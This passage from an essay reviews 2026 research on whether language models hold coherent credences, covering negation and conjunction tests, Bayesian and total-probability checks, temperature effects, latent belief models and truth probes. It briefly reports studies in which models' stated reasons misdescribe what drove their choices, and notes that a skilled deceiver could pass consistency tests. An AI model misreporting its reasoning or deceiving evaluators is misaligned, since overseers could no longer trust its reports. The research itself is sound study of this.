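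Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found even more incoherence in models that had only been pre-trained. They compared the probability of a word such as "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a" with its probability after the negated version of the sentence. Because many words could fit, they rescaled the token probabilities to estimate how likely each word was to be an acceptable continuation. Treating the two estimates as independent, they calculated the chance that exactly one of the two continuations was acceptable and checked whether it exceeded one half.

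The check only requires one probability to be above 50% and the other below, so a pair like 90% and 40% would pass. The 12 models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, still passed it on only about 16% to 23% of items. Size made little difference, as the smallest Gemma model passed it on 18.5% of items and another more than 40 times as large passed it on 19.2%.

On some other rules, larger models did worse. If a Golden Retriever is a dog, it is a mammal, so "mammal" should be at least as acceptable as "dog". The smallest Gemma model satisfied about 80% of such implications better than chance, but the largest did so for only 45%. As model size grew, the models increasingly favoured the more specific word.

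Giving "dog" a higher probability than "mammal" may simply be good prediction, since people usually call a Golden Retriever a dog. It counts as incoherence only if the rescaled probability of a word measures how likely the completed sentence is to be true. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. These results are therefore better evidence of the risks of reading credences from token probabilities than of what the models believe.

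### Conjunctions and the weight of evidence

Models can satisfy one rule almost perfectly and still do poorly on another. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) collected stated probabilities for 50 conjunctions and their parts. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. Two other models with full results made some errors, but no model failed on more than 10% of the items.

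The same models did much worse on what Cho and Koshiyama call dose-response tests, in which evidence for or against an outcome grows stronger over four steps. For instance, the probability that a candidate passes an exam should rise as hours of study increase from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. The three models that made no conjunction errors gave probabilities that moved the wrong way in about 30% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 27% to 47% across all five models.

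A reversal of this kind is consistent with the probability axioms. Someone could coherently think that a candidate who studies for 20 hours is less likely to pass than one who studies for 10, perhaps because only desperate candidates study that long. But the scenarios are meant to rule out such explanations, so a reversal normally indicates a poor response to evidence. Random variation in the answers may cause some reversals, especially if neighbouring steps differ only slightly.

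If the reversals are real, they may be stronger evidence against the view that models have credences than the 70/50 pair is. Someone who always broke the negation rule could still be easy to interpret if they responded properly to evidence, but someone who often became more confident in a claim after hearing evidence against it would not be.

Bayesian updating sets a stricter standard, because it determines how far a credence should move as well as in which direction. Suppose a model gives the bill a 60% chance of becoming law. It also gives an 80% chance that a committee will back the bill if the bill is going to become law, and a 30% chance if it is not. The model is then told that the committee has backed the bill. The prior probability that the committee would back the bill and the bill would become law was 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the prior probability that the committee would back it and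 it would fail was 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. By Bayes' rule, the model's new probability that the bill will become law should be 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12), or 80%.

Any other answer would conflict with the model's own earlier numbers, even if those numbers were wrong. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measure how consistent models' probabilistic beliefs are and reach the conclusion stated in the title.

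### The law of total probability

Frontier models pass the simplest checks more easily than those that require combining several judgments, such as checks based on the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of a claim is the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely the circumstances are. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the committee chair supports the bill, and gives the bill a 90% chance of becoming law if she does and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The bill's overall probability of becoming law should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. If the model answers 70% when asked directly, its answers are incoherent.

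*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested this on seven recent models, asking for each stated probability in a separate call. The models had to infer the relevant circumstance from records in the prompt. In some items, they read reports from several news sources and had to judge from a track record whether one source was careful or careless.

The measure is the gap in log-odds between the direct answer and the answer calculated from the parts. The log-odds of p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap between 70% and 62% is about 0.36, close to the average gap for the least coherent model.

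| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (may be higher) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (may be 0) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (may be 0) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

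To find the persistent gap, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scatter around coherent values as the wording changes, so averaging over wordings would remove much of its gap. Gemini's gaps tend to remain whichever wording is used. DeepSeek's persistent gap is larger than its average gap because DeepSeek is nearly exact on most items but far off on a few, and the persistent measure gives extra weight to large errors.

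Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two models with the smallest average gaps wrote the least before answering, and a given model was no more coherent on the wordings that led it to reason longer. All seven models reasoned to some extent, so these results don't rule out that some reasoning helps.

Difficulty mattered more. When the records stated every number, the average gap on the synthetic items was at most 0.055 for every model. It rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku on items that described the sources only in words like "usually" and required the models to combine several linked claims. The verbal descriptions alone don't explain the larger gaps, because most models did well on fault-diagnosis problems that were also described in words. Almost all the models' probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to 100%. So current frontier models may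 seldom produce pairs like 70% and 50% on questions like these, though they still produce less obvious incoherence.

Within every model, larger gaps went with less accurate answers. This is partly inevitable, because two different answers to the same question cannot both be right. The gap is still a useful sign of inaccuracy when nobody yet knows the truth.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, apply the law to populations. They repeatedly split a population into smaller groups and compare a model's estimate for the whole with its combined estimates for the groups. They treat this comparison as a test of the common assumption that describing a group in the prompt makes the model's output an estimate for that group.

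### How training changes incoherence

The 15 models in the stock-market test all generate text one token at a time, yet their incoherence differed a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, so generating text this way cannot by itself determine how incoherent a model is. Goldstein's argument implies only that some incoherence will remain, which is consistent with both figures.

Cho and Koshiyama offer more direct evidence that training matters. They gave 16 models 60 scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked them to state the probabilities of success and failure separately. The average total ranged from 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 117% for GLM-4.7-flash. When a scenario stated the relevant rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the models reported that rate and the totals were exactly 100%.

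They describe totals above 100% as optimism, but such a total does not by itself show optimism. A model that gives 70% to success and 50% to failure gets the same score as one that gives 50% to success and 70% to failure. The scores are better understood as measuring whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low overall.

Cho and Koshiyama then compared 11 pre-trained models with versions of the same models that developers had trained further for chat. In each pair, the architecture and the pre-training were the same. Further training lowered the average total in all five Qwen pairs, by between 6 and 16 percentage points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by between 15 and 41 points. (Some of the pre-trained Llama models often failed to give a usable answer, which makes their starting totals less certain.)

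Further training did not always make the models more coherent. It moved Qwen3-14B from 116% to almost exactly 100%, but Qwen3-1.7B from 88% to 79% and Llama-3.1-8B from 102% to 122%. An average of 100% may also result from opposite errors that cancel out. Still, the comparison shows that two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in their incoherence, and that developers can change it, whether or not they mean to.

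The totals depended much more on the model than on the language of the question. A single model's totals typically varied by about 1.5 points across six languages, while those of different models in the same language varied by about 7. A change of wording can have a large effect, as the remark about the phone battery did, but not every change does.

### From test scores to beliefs

All these tests assume that the model understands the questions as the researchers intend. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy 2026) gives an example where this assumption seems to fail. Jev had to classify the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill". It gave "pay bill" a probability of 1 when choosing among 150 specific labels, but when choosing among ten broad categories, it favoured "utility" and gave zero to "banking", the category that contains "pay bill".

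In that dataset, "utility" covers things like calculators, but in everyday English an electricity company is a utility. Jev may have held a single view about the request and misunderstood the category. Misunderstandings like this could explain some of the mismatch Joy found on 1,000 such requests, where about 35% of Jev's probability would have to move between categories for its broad and specific answers to agree. Joy therefore treats the results as facts about how consistent the outputs are with one another, and says that claims about a model's internal beliefs would need further evidence.

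A model can also calculate coherent probabilities without believing them. A student who solves an exam problem about a fictional factory with three faulty machines will write down coherent probabilities but has no opinion about the factory. The near-perfect results on Potash's fully specified items may be like this. Conversely, a miscount of 60 returns might show only that the model made a mistake in arithmetic, like Dennett's lemonade seller giving the wrong change, and not that it was more confident of the wide range than of the two narrow ones together.

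A perfect score also requires no knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass all their checks without reading the texts, by giving a probability of one third to every label and two thirds to every negated label.

The hardest question is which numbers to count as the model's credences. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 74% on average, and its stated probabilities to 105%, so they cannot both be accurate measurements of the same credences. The assent formula of Hofweber and colleagues supports using the token probabilities, because Li and colleagues calculated them as the share of "yes" among the "yes" and "no" answers, which is the formula's simplest version. Someone who thinks people's sincere statements reveal their credences might prefer the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities are more coherent, but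 that is a reason to prefer them only if we already expect the model's credences to be coherent.

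## Whether coherent credences lie behind incoherent reports

Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities and stated probabilities could both be distorted measurements of credences that add up to exactly 100% for a statement and its negation. Matta and colleagues' point about measurement applies here. Incoherent numbers show only that the beliefs are incoherent, the method of measuring them is inaccurate, or both. To conclude that the beliefs are incoherent, we need separate evidence that the method is accurate.

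### Checking the method before blaming the beliefs

Matta and colleagues suggest how to get this evidence. A faithful method should give the same number when the wording of a question or answer changes but its meaning doesn't. If a method passes these checks and still yields incoherent numbers, the beliefs themselves are probably incoherent.

Matta and colleagues compared stated probabilities, token probabilities and counts of repeated answers (16 per question), mainly on the model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. One test paired two-step questions, such as "Where did the director of Fight Club grow up?", with the second step alone, "Where did David Fincher grow up?". The second step should be easier, but when they measured confidence by counting answers, the model was more confident about the two-step question 31% of the time. Its stated probabilities were higher for the two-step question only 4.9%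 of the time, mostly because nearly all of them were close to 100%. The researchers conclude that counting answers reveals incoherence in the model itself.

That conclusion seems too strong. Counting fails one of their own checks, since rewording a question changed the resulting confidence by 0.163 on average. The test can also classify coherent people as incoherent. Suppose someone wrongly thinks that Quentin Tarantino, rather than David Fincher, directed Fight Club, and is sure where Tarantino grew up. They might be 90% confident of their answer to "Where did the director of Fight Club grow up?" and only 30% confident of any answer about where Fincher grew up. Their credences are coherent despite the mistake about the director. Some of the 31% may be mistakes of this kind.

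### Why the usual methods might miss a model's credences

Keeling and Street doubt that any of the usual methods tracks credences, even if models have them. A stated probability comes from a random draw, so a model with a credence of 0.7 might write 70%, 65% or 80%, and its report is correct only by luck.

Asking many times reduces the role of luck, but the result then depends on the user's settings, such as the temperature. This is a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before turning them into token probabilities. The lower the temperature, the more often the model produces its likeliest token. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and says "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would say "yes" about 84% of the time at 0.5 and about 60% of the time at 2. Presumably, turning down the temperature does not make the model more confident.

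The temperature can even create incoherence. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election. Asked about each in a separate conversation, a model says "yes" 20%, 30% and 50% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is coherent because the frequencies add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model would say "yes" about 6%, 16% and 50% of the time, which adds up to about 71%.

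Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 may be a natural choice because it usually matches the model's training, as long as the software doesn't exclude unlikely tokens. But they see no positive reason to think that the spread of a model's answers reflects its degree of belief. Replies like "probably" are a further problem for token probabilities, since it is unclear how to combine a 12% probability of that word with a 70% probability of "yes".

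These arguments show only that the methods could fail. Bathroom scales whose readings vary by a kilo still provide evidence of someone's weight, and Keeling and Street themselves think that people's credences probably dispose them to give reports close to those credences. We can test whether scales measure anything by weighing the same people on several different scales and checking whether the readings agree.

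### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder did something similar with language models, using 500 cases in each of three domains. The questions were whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one version of a social science experiment would produce a higher average result than another.

For each case, they asked the model 16 questions in separate prompts. Three were about how likely the claim was, and asked for a number, a choice between five ranges, or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard up to the model, and the other 12 set a standard in one of three ways:

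- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Missing a sick patient is nine times as costly as screening a healthy one.
- A bet gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

Anyone who cares only about the average result should treat these three alike and act when the probability is above 10%. Other versions had thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

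Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For each decision question,

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. Together, α and β fix the threshold at which the model is as likely to act as not, and β determines how sharply it switches. With a threshold of 10% and a β of 3, a model would screen a patient about 92% of the time if z were 20%, and about 10% of the time if z were 5%. With a β of 0.5, those figures would be 60% and 41%, and z would say little about what the model will do. The stated probabilities vary randomly around z. Once z is fixed, the answers have nothing else in common.

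After estimating α and β from some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. These predictions could not succeed for a model whose answers about a case were unrelated to one another.

The formula worked well for the most capable of the nine models. Its predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so one degree of belief per case seems to be enough. For the strongest models, the predictions also stayed accurate in a domain and with a way of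 setting the standard that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to estimate the formula.

A single stated probability was nearly as predictive as all the other answers together, with more than 90% of their predictive power for the best models. This answers much of Keeling and Street's worry about stated probabilities, at least for these models and tasks. Chance still affects each report, but the stated probability is closely connected to what the model decides in other conversations.

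### Framing and shared reasoning

The hidden number z is assumed to be the average of the stated probabilities, so it is on the same scale as they are. If a model wrote 40% whenever it treated something as 33% likely, z would be too high as well. But the model's decisions would show the exaggeration. If told to act when something is at least 33% likely, the model would act only when its stated probability reached about 40%.

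Smolin and Wilder could therefore compare the z at which each model started to act with the threshold it was instructed to use. The strongest model stayed close to the instructed threshold, however the prompt expressed it. Weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often required more confidence to recommend a bet, which may be risk aversion rather than a mistake. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that are not probabilities. The comparison covers only thresholds up to 33.3%, so it doesn't show whether a model that writes 70% acts as though the claim were 70% likely.

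They also tested what happens when answers share a line of reasoning. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain and gave five probabilities after each line. The earlier figure, that about half the variation in stated probabilities depends on the reasoning, comes from this experiment. In a second experiment, the models answered all 16 questions after each line of reasoning. Answers usually predicted one another better when they followed the same line than when they followed different lines about the same case.

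The reasoning therefore shifts the stated probabilities and the decisions together, as a change of mind would, rather than just adding noise to the reports. If the model reasons its way to 70% for a claim about the bill in one conversation and to 50% for its negation in another, each number may accurately report the degree of belief that the reasoning produced. This could explain an isolated pair of incoherent answers, but not a gap that persists in the average over many conversations.

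### Testing one proposition at a time

These results do not show that the hidden degrees of belief are coherent, because all 16 questions about a case concern the same proposition. Smolin and Wilder never ask how likely it is that the patient does *not* have kidney disease. If they had asked another 16 questions about that, they might have found a z of 0.7 for disease and 0.5 for no disease, with each number perfectly predicting its own set of answers. The model's two degrees of belief would then break the negation rule, because they add up to more than 1.

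An experiment of this kind would help show where the incoherence lies. If the stated probabilities totalled 120% but the decisions fitted hidden numbers of 0.6 and 0.4, the incoherence would be in the reports. If the decisions instead fitted 0.7 and 0.5, which also total 120%, it would be hard to attribute the incoherence to the method of measurement. But this result would not support the argument that incoherence disqualifies the outputs as credences, because the evidence that the model's degrees of belief were incoherent would also be evidence that it had them.

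A sceptic could object that a medical risk calculator connected to 16 displays would get a perfect score on the test. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that someone could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Their results matter most to interpretationists, who think that having a belief is largely a matter of behaving as the belief would predict. But even an interpretationist might require a wider range of behaviour than decisions about a single claim, which are all the calculator produces.

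### When choices and reports diverge

Other studies have found that a model's reports leave out something that affects its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked four models or model settings for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

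If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about whether a patient is ill, its diagnosis should add nothing further. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If the 30% reflects all the model's information, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 20 of the 40 turn out to have it but only 10 of the 60 do, the diagnoses must contain information that the stated probability left out.

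Yamin and colleagues found that the model's choice provided some extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Taking the choice into account reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5% to 6% for the two settings of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1.

One might conclude that models know more than they report, but random variation in the reports could produce the same result. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4 in one patient's illness and 0.2 in another's, and happens to write 30% for both. It will be more inclined to diagnose the first patient, who is also more likely to be ill, so its choices will carry information that its reports do not, even though it is hiding nothing. Smolin and Wilder found that the decisions of capable models added little once they had inferred z from all 16 answers, which fits this explanation.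 (The comparison is loose, because those answers included the decisions, and most of the models were different.)

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices shifted towards a diagnosis as its stated probability rose, without assuming how much the models valued each outcome. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, the results were compatible with such a shift in six, and the choices did not shift this way in one, Llama on infants with fever. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its choices are indistinguishable from those of some nearly rational agent whose credences are the stated probabilities. They hold that passing fails to refute the reports but doesn't prove them sincere, because a sufficiently skilled deceiver could pass too.

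They then tested the same models for coherence, using the law of total probability. The models were typically much less coherent than a simple statistical method trained on the patients' data, and those that did well on the choice tests did not necessarily do well on this test. We should expect this if a number can guide choices as a credence does without cohering with the numbers for related claims. As Yamin and colleagues note, someone can truthfully report beliefs that are not fully consistent.

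Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction that their stated beliefs imply. Smolin and Wilder cite that work for the claim that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent, and reply that people contradict themselves in similar ways. Yamin and colleagues add that Pal and colleagues had no formal account of when a belief and an action should correspond. Without one, it is hard to distinguish a mismatch between belief and action from an aversion to betting.

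Models may be worse at reporting the reasons for their choices than at reporting their confidence. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software that differed on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. A simple formula that weighted the differences predicted 80.4% of new choices. But the attribute that the models said had mattered most matched the formula's only 61.0% of the time.

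Some of these disagreements arose because two attributes mattered almost equally. When one clearly dominated, the models named a different one only 11% of the time. Across 314 cases of disagreement, removing the attribute the formula picked out changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the one the model named changed it 36% of the time. So the formula seems to have identified what drove the choices better than the models' stated reasons did. But these results concern only stated reasons, and a model that misreports why it prefers a drug may still report accurately how likely the drug is to work.

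### Probes and the coherence they learn

If reports can mislead, we might hope to find coherent credences by reading a model's internal activity instead. The method that Hess and Levine built on, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe without telling it which sentences are true. Let p be the probe's reading for a sentence and q its reading for the negation. Training tries to minimise

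(p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

Without the second term, a probe could avoid any penalty by giving 0.5 for every sentence. The penalty is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 for readings of 0.7 and 0.5, 0.16 for coherent readings of 0.6 and 0.4, and zero for readings of 1 and 0.

As with Hess and Levine's probes, coherent readings may therefore show only that the training worked, not that the model was already coherent. The second term also discourages uncertainty, so if the model had credences of 0.6 and 0.4 about the bill, training would push the probe's readings from those values towards 1 and 0.

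Incoherent readings are no easier to interpret. The probes that Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined did badly on negated sentences, but the model may still have good information about negation that the probes don't pick up. For example, a probe that reads 0.9 for both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" may only have learned to detect that Paris and France are associated.

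*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the coherence of probes on a larger scale, across 12 models, using sentences about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. The probes were trained on sentences labelled true, false or neither ("neither" covers sentences about invented things). For each sentence, a probe gives three probabilities that add up to 1. Another probe does the same for pairs of sentences joined as "Given x, P".

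The test compares the readings for P, x and "Given x, P". "Given x, P" counts as false only if P is false, so it cannot be more likely to be false than P is. If the probes give "Oslo is in Norway" a 1% chance of being false but give "Given that Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway" a 3% chance, the readings are slightly incoherent.

In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.206% of pairs met all the requirements exactly, but the readings were usually close to coherent. Making them coherent typically required adjusting each probability by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for words, compared with 10 for the 70/50 pair. This comparison favors the probes, because most of their sentences concern settled facts, and readings near 0% or 100% leave less room for large conflicts.

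This near-coherence is also weak evidence about the models' credences, even though the training didn't reward coherence directly. A probe that learned the labels perfectly would give every truth a probability of 1 and every falsehood 0, which is coherent whatever the model believes. We should therefore expect any accurate probe to be nearly coherent. Yamin and colleagues raise a related concern, that labels bring in outside information and make it harder to interpret a probe's readings as the model's own beliefs. Coherent readings about uncertain questions, such as whether a bill will pass, would be stronger evidence, especially if the probe's training had not covered the relations between the claims.

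Even an accurate probe may be detecting something other than belief. Keeling and Street point out that one could predict which claims are true from a model's desires, if the model wanted true claims to be true more strongly than it wanted false claims to be true. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that a state that carries information about truth is not a credence unless it also does what credences do.

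### Goldstein's objection to internal credences

Goldstein argues that even if the internal states of language models are coherent, they don't play one part of a belief's role, which is to combine with desires to determine how good each available action seems. Someone who thinks rain is likely and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella, but might not if either the belief or the desire changed. Goldstein says a language model selects its outputs because they are probable, without reference to any desire. He applies this objection both to token probabilities, such as those in the assent formula of Hofweber and colleagues, and to what probes find.

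In his view, this way of selecting outputs also makes a model's preferences circular. Suppose, for example, that a model's token probabilities mix three rankings of options A, B and C: A–B–C with a weight of 0.4, B–C–A with 0.3 and C–A–B with 0.3. If the software picks the more likely answer to each question, the model chooses A over B (0.7 to 0.3), B over C (0.7 to 0.3) and C over A (0.6 to 0.4). Someone could charge it a small fee for each exchange and bring it back to the option it started with.

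The behaviour that Smolin and Wilder observed looks more like the combination of belief and desire that Goldstein thinks is missing. A model that closely follows its instructions will usually screen a patient with a hidden number of 15% if missing the disease is 9 or 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test, but not if it is only twice or four times as bad, so the same degree of belief leads to different actions when the stakes change. The experiment could not detect circular preferences among three options, because each question offered only two, but a model that compares each option's value with a common standard will not have such preferences.

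Goldstein could reply that the stakes came from the prompt and are not the model's own desires. The model may only be working out what someone with those priorities would do, as an actuary can price an insurance policy without wanting to buy it. That seems right about desires, but the actuary still uses her own opinion of how likely an accident is. Similarly, a model could take its priorities from the prompt and still use its own credences. Yamin and colleagues did not tell the models how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the models' choices still tended to follow their stated probabilities. Something in those models must have determined how much confidence was enough for a diagnosis, whether or not it counts as a desire.

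A model that chooses words by their probability can also compare actions by their value. Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before answering. A model can write out an estimate of the chance of disease, weigh it against the costs and reach a conclusion, which then makes "recommend screening" the probable next words. People who work out a decision on paper also end by writing down whatever the calculation supports.

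Goldstein's objection is stronger against probes. Smolin and Wilder calculated the hidden number from a model's answers and did not look for it inside the model. Probes do find something inside, but it may not drive the model's decisions. There is some evidence that the two are connected. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* calls a belief stable if the probe's reading stays high when the model considers the belief alongside other claims that it does not reject. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more, on average, when a user repeatedly asked "Are you sure about that?" or something similar. This held in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

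A more direct test would change the internal state that a probe reads and then ask all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's questions. If raising the reading from 10% to 40% raised the stated probability and also made the model more willing to screen the patient and accept the bet, the state would play much of the role of a credence. If only the stated probability changed, the state would affect the model's reports of its confidence but not its decisions, and Goldstein would be right about that state.
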